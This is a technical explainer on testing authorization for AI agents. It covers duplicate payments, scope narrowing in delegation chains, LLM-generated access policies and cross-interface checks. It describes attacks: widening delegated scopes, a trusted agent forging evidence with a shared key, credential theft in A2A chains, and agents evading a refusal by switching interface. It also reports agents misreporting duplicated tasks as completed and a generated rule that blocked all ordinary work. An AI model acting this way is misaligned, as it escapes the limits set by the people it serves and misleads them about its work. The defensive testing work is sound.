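In 90% of the LIMBO runs in which an agent duplicated an action, the agent reported the task as completed. The payment service's log is better evidence than the agent's report, but it shows what the service sent and may not show what the bank did with it.

Wang (2026), in *Matoi*, checked the receiving side in several experiments on a system that authorizes agents' actions. In one, scripted agents posted comments on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The system sent 20 requests, and Wang then retrieved every page of the comment list and found exactly 20 comments. Reading every page matters because a duplicate could be on any of them.

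In two of the GitHub runs, Wang suppressed the confirmation after the comment had gone through. The system recorded the outcome as unknown, found the comment on GitHub and didn't send it again. The experiment used only two discussion threads and ran each scenario once for each version of the system.

Counting outgoing requests would have missed the duplicates in Wang's local experiment, which used a separate receiver. There, 26 requests produced 28 entries because Wang deliberately made the receiver store one request twice in two of the runs. The system detected the duplicates and marked them as conflicts, but couldn't prevent them. The provider can use the same method by running its suite once against a fake bank that makes every payment twice. Every test should then fail, which shows that the count would catch a duplicate.

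The tester should count transfers rather than rely on the account balance. If the bank pays twice and then reverses one payment, the balance is right but the second payment still happened, so Li counts it as a duplicate. Wang also ran tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark with a simulated bank whose payment tool records each transaction without reducing the balance. A balance check there would pass however many times the agent paid. Wang compared the transactions instead and found exactly one new transfer in each of the ten tests with a repeated request.

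Each transfer also needs a reference that identifies the attempt that produced it. Two €500 transfers to the same supplier could be one payment made twice, or the correct payments for A-1072 and A-1073. For its local receiver, Matoi accepts an entry as confirmation only if its destination, content, sender and attempt reference all match.

The remaining difficulty is knowing when to stop looking. In a test environment, the tester can release every delayed request, wait until all the queues are empty, and then count. In production, nobody may know whether a request is still on its way. In two runs, Wang stopped the system just after it had recorded that it was about to send a request. The receiver's records showed that nothing had arrived, but the restarted system treated the outcome as unknown, because its own records would have looked the same if the request had gone through.

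Matoi never resends a payment just because its entry is missing, and it keeps the amount reserved, indefinitely if necessary. With a €500 invoice, for example, the supplier may still be waiting for the money, so the provider needs a rule for when a person contacts the bank.

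## Authority passed along a chain of four parties

An approval may pass through several agents before it reaches the service that acts on it. Suppose Firm A's clerk lets the accounts-payable agent read invoice A-1072 and prepare a payment. The agent asks another company's matching agent to compare the invoice with the delivery records, and the matching agent then tells the payment service to pay. The payment service can confirm that the request came from the matching agent, but that doesn't show whether the clerk allowed a payment.

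Delegation is passing some of one's authority to another agent or service. Agents can delegate tasks across company boundaries through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google introduced in April 2025. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) points out that under version 1.0.0 each agent knows only its immediate caller, so the original person's identity is lost after the first handover. The protocol also leaves the limits of authority to each agent's developers, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents. A request has no field for the operation the caller wants, so the receiving agent must infer it from the message.

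OAuth has a similar gap. Its token exchange standard can list the earlier participants, but only for information. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard doesn't define how to check the path between those participants.

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, built a healthcare reimbursement workflow with invented data to find out which checks would close this gap. A client asks a patient agent for a reimbursement. The patient agent writes an authorization that sets the maximum amount, beneficiary, insurance coverage, treatment and permitted action. A hospital agent validates the claim and sends it to an insurance agent for a decision. The hospital agent calls the insurance agent directly, but the authority comes from the patient's side.

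### What each layer checks

The researchers ran the workflow in four configurations, each of which keeps the checks of the one before.

| Configuration | What it adds | What the receiver can check |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | Only what the A2A application itself checks |
| Caller context | A signed statement from the direct caller about itself and the claim | The statement comes from the expected caller |
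| Authorization evidence | A record of the origin, the authorization, the path so far and the expiry time | Nobody without the shared key has changed the authorization, the path is the expected one, and the evidence is current and unused |
| Signed request | A new signature for every request, covering its sender, receiver, text and security data | This sender made this request for this receiver, and nobody has changed or reused it |

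The evidence contains a hash of the authorization, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The insurance agent recomputes the hash from the authorization it received and compares the two. A message authentication code (HMAC) protects the evidence. Anyone with the secret key can both create and check such a code, and in this prototype all components that create or check evidence share one key.

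The last two layers cover different failures. The hospital agent could sign a genuine request but attach evidence it had already used, and a thief could attach valid evidence to their own request. The insurance agent therefore also checks that the layers agree, for example that the sender of the request is the caller named in the context.

All of this took a median of 5.1 milliseconds of processing on one computer, excluding network time. Model calls take much longer. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) timed a similar design with a working model, whose calls took about 2.7 seconds per delegation.

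### Fifteen attacks

All four configurations completed the legitimate workflow, which gives the attacks a positive control. The researchers then tried 15 attacks from five families.

| Family | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Pretend to be another participant | Refused |
| Request integrity | Change the text, the caller context or the authorization evidence in a signed request | All three refused |
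| Authorization | Change the amount, beneficiary, coverage, treatment or permitted action | All five refused |
| Delegation | Add an unexpected participant, change the final destination, or add a permission to a delegated scope | The first two refused, the added permission accepted |
| Freshness | Reuse a request, reuse the evidence, or present expired evidence | All three refused |

In the attack that succeeded, the researchers added permission to approve reimbursements to the scope that the patient agent had passed to the hospital agent. The path verification code checked that the right participants appeared in the right order and that the path ended at the insurance agent. Both were still true, but the code never compared one scope with the next.

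Donno and colleagues ran this test on the path verifier alone and caution that it doesn't show the whole system can be bypassed. An outsider who edited the path would also need the shared key to produce a matching HMAC.

However, testing only complete requests might have hidden the gap. If a tester adds the permission to a request that the sender has already signed, the signature check rejects the request, and the test passes even though the path verifier ignores scopes. In the test that changed the caller context, the signature check on the whole request also rejected it before the separate check on the caller context ran, so the result doesn't show that the separate check works. To reach that check, the tester has to change the context, leave its old signature in place, then sign the whole request with the sender's real key.

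### Scope may only narrow

The path verifier lacked one condition, which is that each scope must be contained in the one before it:

Scope(i + 1) ⊆ Scope(i)

For the accounts-payable agent, the check looks like this:

| | Clerk's grant to the accounts-payable agent | Valid grant to the matching agent | Widened grant to the matching agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Read invoice, prepare payment | Read invoice | Read invoice, approve payment |
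| Invoices | A-1072, A-1073 | A-1072 | A-1072 |
| Limit | €500 | €500 | €500 |
| Expires | 17:00 | 16:00 | 16:00 |
| Further handovers allowed | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Decision | | Accept | Refuse |

The code removes every action on the old list from the new list and refuses if any remain, as "approve payment" does here. It checks the invoices the same way, and requires that the limit and expiry time don't increase and that the number of further handovers falls.

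Other designs apply the rule to different things. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) compares the task's purpose, the kinds of data, the operations, the destinations and the number of handovers left. *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) is stricter about actions and resources, which must stay the same, while the budget and lifetime can shrink but not grow.

The comparison is easy to get subtly wrong, so testing one widened grant isn't enough. Each attempt below would get past a different faulty check.

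| Attempt | Faulty check that would accept it |
|---|---|
| Replace "prepare payment" with "approve payment" | One that only counts permissions |
| The clerk grants reading and preparing, the agent passes on only reading, and the matching agent passes on both | One that compares every scope with the clerk's original grant |
| Pass on an empty list of firms, then add Firm B at the next handover | One that treats an empty list as "no limit" |
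| Change "firm-a" to "firm-ab" | One that compares only the beginning of the name |
| Move the expiry time from 17:00 to 18:00 | One that compares only actions |

In *NostrAgent* (2026), an identity system for agents, an empty list of resources means "unrestricted", so an operator doesn't have to list every resource at the start. But in ordinary set logic, an empty list is contained in every other list, so an agent limited to Firm A can pass on an empty list, and the next agent can pass on Firm B. Both handovers satisfy the rule, yet the chain has lost its limit. *NostrAgent* acknowledges this weakness and rejects empty lists for capabilities. *Txn-Tokens* (2026), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft for tokens that services pass along within one organization's systems, requires the server to reject a request if it can't determine the scope of the original token.

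The right result for the expiry test depends on the policy. Suresh and Gao don't let a delegated token outlive its parent, but the IETF draft lets a server replace a token with one that lasts longer, as long as the new token permits no additional actions.

The tester should try each attempt both when creating a grant and when presenting a chain to the service. DelegateGuard refuses to create a widened grant, but a dishonest agent might skip the official function and assemble one by hand, so the second test should use a widened chain built that way. AgentCap's gateway checks every handover, from last to first, before it forwards a call. The positive controls are a narrower scope and an identical one.

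Models attempt such things when someone plants instructions in what they read. Tran-Truong and colleagues built 45 attacks, a third of them attempts to widen authority, and paired each with a permitted request. Two open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, and DelegateGuard blocked every one. But the researchers prove that checks of this kind can't prevent a leak to a destination that the user has authorized and an outsider can see. For example, if the matching agent is allowed to email the supplier, a narrow scope doesn't control what it puts in the email.

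### A trusted participant raises the limit

In a separate experiment, Donno and colleagues made the hospital agent dishonest. It held its own signing key and the shared key for the authorization evidence. It raised an authorization's limit from €120 to €9,000 and computed a new hash. It then added its usual entry to the path, which produced a new, valid HMAC, and signed a fresh request. The request passed every check, including those in the insurance application.

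The 15 attacks also included a change to the maximum amount, which the prototype rejected because the attacker in that earlier test couldn't produce new evidence to match the new amount. The HMAC worked correctly both times, since it only establishes that someone with the key made the evidence. The patient, hospital and insurance agents all had reason to hold that key.

A negative test therefore has to specify who is attacking and what they hold. An outsider could not raise the amount, but the hospital agent could. Tests should include trusted participants like this agent, which needed the shared key to add its own entry to the path. For each participant, the tester should list every key and credential it uses in normal operation, give all of them to the attacker, and see which limits still hold.

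Less obviously, the insurance agent could also forge evidence, because the shared key it needs to check evidence can also create it. Prakash objects that in designs based on shared secrets, every verifier is a potential forger. If the patient later disputed a €9,000 claim, the evidence in the insurer's records wouldn't prove who had agreed to what.

Public-key signatures remove this problem. The patient agent signs the authorization with a private key that nobody else has, and the others verify it with a public key that can't create signatures. The test then gives the hospital agent all its own keys and checks that the €9,000 request fails and the same request for €120 succeeds.

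The chain needs both the signature and the narrowing rule. The rule wouldn't have caught this attack, because the hospital agent replaced the original authorization, leaving no earlier limit of €120 to compare with. A signature on the original authorization wouldn't by itself stop the hospital agent from adding a permission when it delegates to somebody else.

Even with both, the patient agent could write €9,000 at the start, because in the prototype it creates the authorization and the client's consent appears only as a symbolic entry. The later checks would have no basis for rejecting the higher amount. If the provider also wants to protect the client from the patient agent, the client has to sign the limit.

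Lotfi and colleagues found eleven attacks on A2A that a properly authenticated participant can carry out while following every rule in the specification. In one, a user delegates to agent A, which delegates to agent B, which delegates to agent C. Agent C asks for a credential, and the request travels back up the chain with no indication of who made it. The user sees what looks like a request from agent A and supplies the credential. If agent B belongs to an attacker, it can keep a copy as the credential passes through. A test suite that sent only malformed or unsigned messages would not find this attack. The researchers reported it to A2A's maintainers, who are working with them on a fix.

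### What 500 refusals establish

Donno and colleagues repeated five of their attacks 100 times each, and the prototype refused all 500 attempts. It also accepted all 400 repetitions of the legitimate workflow.

Code of this kind is deterministic, so the same input in the same state gives the same answer. Repeating an attack 100 times therefore adds little to trying it once, though it can reveal a refusal that depends on timing or on something left over from an earlier run. The 500 attempts make such faults less likely for these five attacks. The researchers say the results don't estimate the chance of detecting an arbitrary attack.

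The 500 attempts consisted of five attacks that the researchers had chosen, so their failure doesn't establish a success rate for all possible attacks. If the attempts had been a random sample of those attacks, no successes would suggest a rate below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. None of the five came from the authorization or delegation families, and the prototype would have refused all 500 attempts whether or not it compared scopes. The added permission succeeded in a test that ran once, and that result is conclusive.

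A test that makes 500 attempts is more useful if it varies the input. Prakash made 100 attempts to widen a scope by adding tools, raising the budget or extending the expiry time, and two separate implementations rejected them all.

When a service has few permissions, the tester can try every pair of an old scope and a new one. If the accounts-payable service has ten permissions, there are 1,024 possible scopes and 1,048,576 pairs. In a valid pair, each permission is in both scopes, in the old one only, or in neither, so the code must accept 3¹⁰ = 59,049 pairs and refuse the other 989,527. At 5 milliseconds per pair, the full test takes about an hour and a half. It covers only the list of actions in a single handover, so amounts, times and longer chains still need their own cases.

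### Duplicates, restarts and several verifiers

The experiment used one insurance agent and sent it one request at a time. Donno and colleagues didn't test simultaneous duplicates, restarts or several copies of a verifier, and make no claims about those cases.

Their description suggests all three deserve a test, because each agent keeps its own in-memory list of used nonces and adds a nonce only after the other checks succeed. The payment tests for invoice A-1072 cover the same situations. In a chain, the tester should repeat those tests from each agent, because any agent might retry.

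The narrowing rule can't keep helpers from jointly exceeding a budget. Suppose the accounts-payable agent may spend €500 and allows each of two helpers to spend €500. Neither helper's limit exceeds the agent's, so both grants are valid, but together they allow €1,000. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that comparing scopes can't determine which of two helpers may use the last unit of a budget. In Prakash's design, the budget in a token limits only that token, and another part of the system has to track the total. In a test of that part, both helpers try to spend €500 at the same moment through different payment servers, and the test passes if the test bank records only one transfer.

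## Turning written policies into code and tests

A service can compare two scopes automatically because each is already a list. But most permissions start as sentences in a contract or staff handbook, and somebody has to turn them into code before a service can enforce them. Many companies put that code in a policy engine, a program that receives a description of a request and returns "allow" or "deny". Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used engine, takes rules written in the Rego language. Few finance managers know Rego, so researchers have tried using language models to translate the policies, and often to write the tests as well.

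### From one sentence to code

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a system that turns written policies into both code and tests. For example, Firm A's finance manager might give it the sentence "Clerks may prepare payments for their own firm's approved invoices up to €500."

The system first checks that the text is an access rule, meaning a statement that someone may or may not act on a resource. It also replaces pronouns and splits compound sentences, so "nurses may read prescriptions but may not change them" becomes two rules. A model then extracts six parts.

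| Part | Extracted from the manager's sentence |
|---|---|
| Decision | Allow |
| Subject | Clerk |
| Action | Prepare payment |
| Resource | Invoice |
| Condition | The invoice belongs to the clerk's firm, the invoice is approved, and the payment is at most €500 |
| Purpose | None |

The system compares these parts with the company's own list of valid roles, actions and resources, and stops if the subject, action or resource is missing. The model then writes the Rego. For this sentence, it might look like this:

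```rego
package payments

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.role == "clerk"
    input.action == "prepare_payment"
    input.invoice_firm == input.clerk_firm
    input.status == "approved"
    input.amount <= 500
}
```

The "default" line makes the engine refuse every request that no rule allows. The engine allows a request only if all five lines inside the braces are true.

The system then compiles the code, checks its style and generates tests from the six extracted parts. One positive and one negative test could be:

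```rego
test_allowed if {
    allow with input as {
        "role": "clerk", "action": "prepare_payment",
        "clerk_firm": "A", "invoice_firm": "A",
        "status": "approved", "amount": 500
    }
}

test_refused if {
    not allow with input as {
        "role": "clerk", "action": "prepare_payment",
        "clerk_firm": "A", "invoice_firm": "B",
        "status": "pending", "amount": 9000
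    }
}
```

### Why 98.9% is weak evidence

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy ran the system on 485 access rules from an existing dataset. It rejected 96 as too ambiguous, and the code for another 18 didn't compile. Of the remaining 371 policies, 305 passed their positive tests (82.2%) and 367 passed their negative tests (98.9%).

The second figure is much weaker evidence, although it looks better. If the Rego policy above contained only its "default" line, the engine would refuse every request. A set of 371 such policies would vacuously pass all the negative tests and fail all the positive ones.

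Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute the high negative rate to refusal by default. They also tried generating the tests with fixed rules instead of a model. The positive rate fell to 62.1%, but the negative rate fell only to 97.1%, which suggests that a negative test usually passes even when it is badly constructed.

Each policy's positive and negative test results need to be read together. Since 66 policies failed the positive test and only 4 failed the negative one, at least 62 refused both the request they should have refused and the one they should have allowed. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most of the positive failures to badly generated tests for complicated rules, and they may be right. But without a working positive control, the negative passes are weak evidence that those policies refuse the right requests.

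### Breaking one condition at a time

The negative test above is poor even with a working positive control, because it breaks three conditions at once. If the model had left out the line that compares the firms, the engine would still refuse the request because the invoice is pending and the payment is too large.

Each of the three conditions can be present or missing, so the code has eight possible versions. The test passes on seven of them and fails only if all three conditions are missing.

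A better method starts from a request that the policy should allow and changes one thing.

| Test | Invoice's firm | Status | Payment | Required decision | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive control | A | Approved | €500 | Allow | The code refuses everything, or requires less than €500 |
| Wrong firm | B | Approved | €500 | Refuse | No check on the firm |
| Not approved | A | Pending | €500 | Refuse | No check on the status |
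| Over the limit | A | Approved | €500.01 | Refuse | No limit, or a higher one |

Of the eight versions, only the complete one passes all three negative tests. The tester adds one more test for the role, such as a supplier trying to prepare the payment, and one for the action, such as a clerk trying to approve it.

Some conditions can fail in several ways. If the code checks that an invoice's status isn't "pending" instead of checking that it is "approved", the third test will pass but a disputed invoice will get through, so the tester needs a case for each status. When more than one rule can allow an action, the tester should start from a request that only one rule allows. For example, if managers may prepare any payment at their firm, a clerk who is also a manager can correctly prepare payment for a pending invoice.

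Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy added a limited version of this method in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026). Their newer system looks for negative tests that the code would allow and changes each one to break one condition. Such tests can occur when the model gives a record's owner and the requester the same identity. The system doesn't change other negative tests, even those that break several conditions.

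The repair also takes the conditions from the generated code, so it can hide a fault in that code. Suppose the model left out the €500 limit. The request for €500.01 would then meet every condition in the code, so the system would treat the test as wrong and change another part of the request, such as the role. The engine would refuse the altered request, and the test would pass without revealing that the limit was missing. The system checks the code against the original sentence for conditions on ownership ("their own records") and status ("pending"), but not for amounts.

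Positive tests have the same problem, because the system adds any field that the code requires but the test lacks. If the model invented a condition, the repaired test would satisfy it. A tester should take the conditions from the manager's sentence, never from the code.

The newer system produced code that compiled, met style requirements and passed its tests for 50.3% of 372 rules, compared with 15.3% for a single prompt to the same model. Most of the gap arose because the single prompt returned code for only 77 rules. On those 77, the newer system succeeded for 90.9% and the single prompt for 74.0%.

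A rule that forbids something needs a different test. For "clerks must not approve payments", a model may write only a default refusal and no explicit prohibition. A test in which a clerk tries to approve a payment then passes until somebody adds a broader permission. To catch this, the tester temporarily adds a rule that lets everyone approve payments, then checks that the engine still refuses the clerk and allows a manager. Eight of the 77 rules in Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy were prohibitions. The single prompt produced a working prohibition for three of them, and the newer system did so for seven.

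### One misreading in both the code and the tests

The manager at Firm A wrote "approved invoices up to €500", and the model wrote code that applies the limit to each payment. Nobody at Firm A chose that interpretation. If the manager meant the size of the invoice, a clerk can now pay an €800 invoice in two payments of €400.

All the tests above would still pass despite the misreading, because Prose2Policy writes both the code and the tests from the same six parts, which already contain the mistake. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge this risk and plan to separate writing the code from writing the tests, perhaps by using different models or involving a person.

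*Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used one model to write a policy from an application's code, comments and documentation, and a different model to write tests from the same material. Where possible, the second model wrote pairs of permitted and forbidden requests that differed in a single condition, and it cited the lines that supported each expected decision. The researchers tried this on 228 public software projects. Policies written in the OpenFGA language gave the expected decision in 98.2–99.6% of tests, but those written in Rego did so in only 76.3–80.2%.

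A disagreement between a test and a policy can reveal an error in either one. In one bookstore application, a test expected a refusal but the policy allowed the request. The policy was right, since a comment in the code showed that the developers had made an exception for one named publisher. Reparo rechecks such cases against the application's own material, which is safer than adjusting the test to fit the policy. Mostofa and colleagues reviewed 390 tests by hand and judged 91.5–96.9% correct, depending on the group. However, two models can still misread the same sentence in the same way, in which case the test and policy agree and the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

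Asking the manager about a specific request can reveal an ambiguity in the policy before anyone writes code. The best examples are requests that one reading of the policy allows and another forbids. One could ask, "The invoice is for €800. A clerk prepares a payment of €400. Must the service refuse?" The manager can answer at once, although the original sentence supports either answer. A request for €9,000 would not help, because both readings forbid it.

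*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome et al., 2026) gives another example, from a music-sharing app. Band members may download tracks, and "the producer may also download any track". This could mean that the producer doesn't have to be in the band, or that only a band member who is also the producer may download. Asking whether the app must refuse a producer from outside the band settles which meaning is intended.

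Such ambiguities can greatly change measured results. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested a system that turns written policies into rules for blocking an agent's tool calls. In one benchmark, the policy requires an airline's agent to get a "yes" from the customer before it changes a booking. An agent without the blocking rules broke this policy in 66.3% of its changes if each change needs its own "yes", but in 36.8% if one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced together.

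People who write examples or rules by hand can also misread a policy. Yu and colleagues wrote 16 airline rules as an independent check. In a replay of recorded conversations, the model's rules refused 228 calls, and the handwritten rules also refused all of them. But both sets implemented "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" as a ban on any change to the reservation's flights or cabin, although another clause lets these passengers change cabin if they keep the same flights. A separate review of 43 refusals found that four had blocked legitimate cabin changes. An example of a permitted change just outside the ban, such as changing only the cabin, would have exposed the misreading.

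### Static checks and recorded traffic

A static check, which examines a rule without running it, can find some faults without knowing what the policy's author meant. In NOMOS, a model proposes rules by choosing conditions from a fixed list and naming the tools each rule should block. Ordinary code then compares every proposal with the tool descriptions. These checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposals for the airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer.

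One of the retailer's clauses requires the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model proposed a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate customers, so the agent could never help anyone. The accounts-payable agent would get stuck in the same way if it had to verify a supplier's bank details before every action, including looking them up. Negative tests wouldn't find this fault, because a stuck agent does nothing forbidden.

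To measure the value of the checks, Yu and colleagues turned them all off for another set of proposals. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five resulting retailer rules could not work.

A rule can also fail by never blocking anything. In a simulated Slack workspace, the model attached a condition that reads a field called "recipient" to tools that have no such field, so the rule never applied to them. As a result, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. After an automatic repair, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 14.3% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 57.1% before the repair and 90.5% without any rules. Many of those tasks involved a channel or link that the agent had found while reading, and the repaired rule blocks anything the user hasn't named.

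Static checks can't detect a rule that means the opposite of the policy. A telecom company's policy required the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". A model turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when the agent should send them. The rule passed every static check. A model that made the same mistake when writing tests would have expected a refusal for overdue bills, so those tests would have passed too.

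Yu and colleagues found the faulty rule by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without the rules had completed its task. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations. The same condition blocked none of the 44 calls to a tool for restoring a phone line, so only its use on payment requests needed fixing.

The replay works as a large set of positive controls, and the accounts-payable provider could replay last month's payments for the same purpose. Someone should first check that those payments were correct, because an agent can complete a task and still break a rule.

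### Proofs about every request

A test covers one request, but for some policy languages a tool can check all possible requests at once. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services, has a tool that translates a policy into logical formulas. A program called a solver then searches for a request that the policy allows but that breaks a stated limit. For Firm A, the solver would look for any combination of clerk, invoice and payment over €500 that the policy allows. If no such request exists, the tool has proved that the policy enforces the limit. Otherwise it returns the request it found, which the tester can keep as a negative test.

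AutoCedar uses this tool with two kinds of limit, which it works out from small statements that a person or a model has approved. A "floor" is a set of requests the policy must allow, and a "ceiling" is the most it may allow. A policy that refuses everything satisfies every ceiling but fails the floors, so the floors serve as positive controls. AutoCedar sets both kinds of limit before a model writes the policy, so the model can correct the policy but can't change the limits to make a bad one pass.

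Vatsa and colleagues tried this on 200 requirements for which they already had a correct policy. AutoCedar's policy was equivalent to the correct one in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. AutoCedar finished 197 cases, so 19 of its policies passed every check but still differed from the correct policy. That can happen because the solver compares the policy only with the approved limits, not with the original requirement.

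The wrong vocabulary can have the same effect. If the music app records that a user is a "band member" but not which band they belong to, a member of any band can download the album. Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check can detect this, because the floors and ceilings use the same vocabulary. The accounts-payable service would have the same fault if it recorded that somebody was a clerk but not at which firm.

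Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used Cedar for agents that work with medical records. They started from a written policy with 88 rules, of which an earlier team had coded 23 by hand. One model writes the rules in Cedar, and Cedar's tools check for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never apply. Another model judges, in two further steps, whether the coded rules match the prose, so the automatic proof covers only the rules' form and consistency.

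Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs through their policy. It blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record on ordinary tasks, and all 99 such runs on tasks designed to manipulate the agent. The share blocked ranged from 94% to 100%, depending on the setup. Many of the refusals on ordinary tasks may be right, because the written policy requires a confirmation that the recorded agents often hadn't obtained. But a policy that refused every write would have blocked all of these runs, and Mondl and colleagues didn't measure whether an agent could still do useful work under theirs.

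### What the calling program still decides

A proof about a policy covers the decisions the policy gives for the facts it receives, but not the separate program that has to collect those facts, request a decision and act on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the more general point that enforcement guarantees hold only if every request goes through the check and the surrounding code works correctly.

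Many of the rules that Mondl and colleagues published depend on flags that the calling program sets beforehand, such as whether the user has confirmed a write or whether the agent has already made the same write. For example, the user must have confirmed a review of the patient's allergies before a prescription. The program sets that flag by searching earlier messages for words such as "checked", "verified" or "none". A solver could prove that no prescription gets through while the flag is false, but not that anybody had reviewed the allergies. In the accounts-payable service, a program that searched a manager's email for the word "approved" would also find it in "not approved yet".

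The flags are false until the program sets them. This default is safe for the confirmation flag, because the policy blocks the write when that flag is false. But if the program fails to detect a repeated write, the duplicate flag stays false and the rule against duplicates won't block the write.

The published policy also begins with a rule that permits everything, and the other rules forbid particular actions. This reverses Cedar's default of refusing requests. Several of the prohibitions list the tools that can write by name, so they wouldn't apply to a new one until somebody added it.

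In Rego, a policy without the "default" line returns no answer when no rule matches. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy warn that some programs may treat this as permission. The policy engine can also have faults. According to *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026), Cedar's developers proved properties of a mathematical model of the language, but relied on random tests to compare that model with the engine that companies run.

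The provider needs tests that go through the payment service as well as tests of the policy alone. Each of the following tests starts with a €500 payment that the policy would normally allow.

| What the tester changes | Required result |
|---|---|
| Stop the policy engine | The payment service refuses, and the test bank records no transfer |
| Make the engine return no decision | The same |
| Make the engine return "deny" | The same, which shows that the service obeys the answer |
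| Leave the invoice's status out of the facts sent to the engine | The engine refuses, and the test bank records no transfer |
| Replace the manager's approval with an email that reads "not approved yet" | The engine receives the status "pending" and refuses, and the test bank records no transfer |

After each test, the tester undoes the change and sends the payment again. This time it should reach the test bank.

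## The same action attempted through five interfaces

Those tests all go through the payment service, but an agent often has more than one way to get the same result. Suppose the provider wants to stop the accounts-payable agent from changing suppliers' bank details, so it removes the MCP tool that does this. If the agent can also use a web browser, it can still make the change by opening the supplier's page, typing a new account number and clicking "Save".

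In *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) tested a system that applies one rule across five interfaces: graphical interfaces, command lines, APIs, scripts and MCP servers. A tester could try the same forbidden change through each of them.

| Interface | Attempt to change Orlebar Freight's bank details |
|---|---|
| Graphical | Edit the account number on the supplier's page and click "Save" |
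| Command line | Run the provider's command for updating a supplier |
| API | Send an update request to the supplier endpoint |
| Script | Put a new account number in the file that a nightly import script reads |
| MCP | Call the tool for changing supplier details |

After each attempt, the tester checks that the supplier's record in the database still has the old account number. For the script, the tester checks after the import has run. As a positive control, a finance manager who is allowed to change bank details makes the same change through each interface.

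### One decision, separate tickets

Zhu and Wang's system first translates a request into a description of its effect, with ten fields that include the person or agent acting, the operation, the resource and the recipient. The system applies its policy only to this description, so a click and a typed command with the same effect get the same decision. If the policy allows the request, the system issues a single-use ticket. When the agent presents the ticket, the system translates the request again, compares the new description with the ticket, and checks that nothing relevant has changed in the meantime.

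Each ticket works only at the interface for which the system issued it. The policy would give the same answer at any interface, but interfaces often fill in missing details differently. For example, a payment form might schedule a payment for its due date, while the equivalent command pays at once. If an agent presents a ticket at the wrong interface, the system cancels the ticket and the agent has to ask again.

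### The 1,732 scenarios

The experiment covered 12 kinds of effect, such as deleting a document, sending a message, recording a ledger entry and granting someone access. Zhu and Wang wrote eight examples of each and tried them through all five interfaces, for a total of 480 permitted requests (12 × 8 × 5). Another 480 requests looked similar but named a resource or recipient outside the agent's permission, and the remaining 772 scenarios were harder.

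| Scenario | Number | Required result | Example in accounts payable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries a forbidden action through another interface | 384 | Refuse | The agent can't change bank details with the MCP tool, so it tries the web page |
| The agent presents a ticket at the wrong interface | 96 | Cancel the ticket, then allow the action with a new one | The agent gets a ticket for a payment on the web page and presents it to the API |
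| Something changes between the approval and the action | 96 | Refuse | Someone edits the supplier's record after the manager approves a payment |
| The request comes from an interface that isn't on the system's list | 96 | Refuse | The request comes from a new mobile app |
| Two permitted steps add up to a forbidden one | 100 | Allow the first step and refuse the second | The agent reads a confidential contract, then emails it to an outsider |

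Zhu and Wang ran every scenario on two versions of the software, one that called the system directly and one that sent requests through a queue. All 3,464 runs gave the required result. They wrote both the scenarios and the system, so the perfect score is good evidence that the system matches its design, but much weaker evidence that it would stop tricks they didn't think of. They keep the code and scenarios private, so nobody else can rerun the experiment.

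### What each control adds

More usefully, Zhu and Wang used an ablation to work out how many scenarios the system would get right with only some of its controls.

| Controls in place | Correct scenarios | Scenarios it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A guard on the graphical interface only | 576 (33.3%) | 384 forbidden requests at the other four interfaces, and all 772 harder scenarios |
| A check for changed data only | 672 (38.8%) | 480 forbidden requests, 384 attempts through another interface, 96 misplaced tickets and 100 combinations |
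| One policy for all five interfaces | 1,440 (83.1%) | 96 misplaced tickets, 96 changes after approval and 100 combinations |
| All controls | 1,732 (100%) | None |

The percentages depend heavily on the mix of scenarios. A system that allowed everything would get the 480 permitted requests right and score 27.7%, so the guard on the graphical interface adds only 96 correct refusals. A system that refused everything would reach the right final decision in 66.7% of scenarios, twice the guard's score. The last column is therefore a better guide to what a provider needs.

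In these scenarios, the shared policy stops all 384 attempts to get around a refusal by changing interface. It fails where the answer depends on more than the current request. The policy doesn't record which interface a ticket came from, whether the data has changed since the approval, or what the agent did earlier. Zhu and Wang didn't remove the checks for these three things one at a time, but each group of failures matches one missing check. The ablation compares sets of rules on paper, and Zhu and Wang warn against comparing its figures with attack rates for real products.

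They also ran 168 tests of what can go wrong between issuing a ticket and using it. In 12 of these, after an action had gone through at one interface, the agent obtained a new ticket for the same action at another. The system refused the second attempt every time. The provider could add this case to its tests by paying invoice A-1072 on the web page, sending the same payment through the API, and counting the transfers at the test bank.

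### Permitted steps that are forbidden together

In the 100 combination scenarios, the agent reads a confidential document through one interface and then tries to send the document's content to an outsider through another. The agent has permission for each step, so a policy that checks each request separately allows both.

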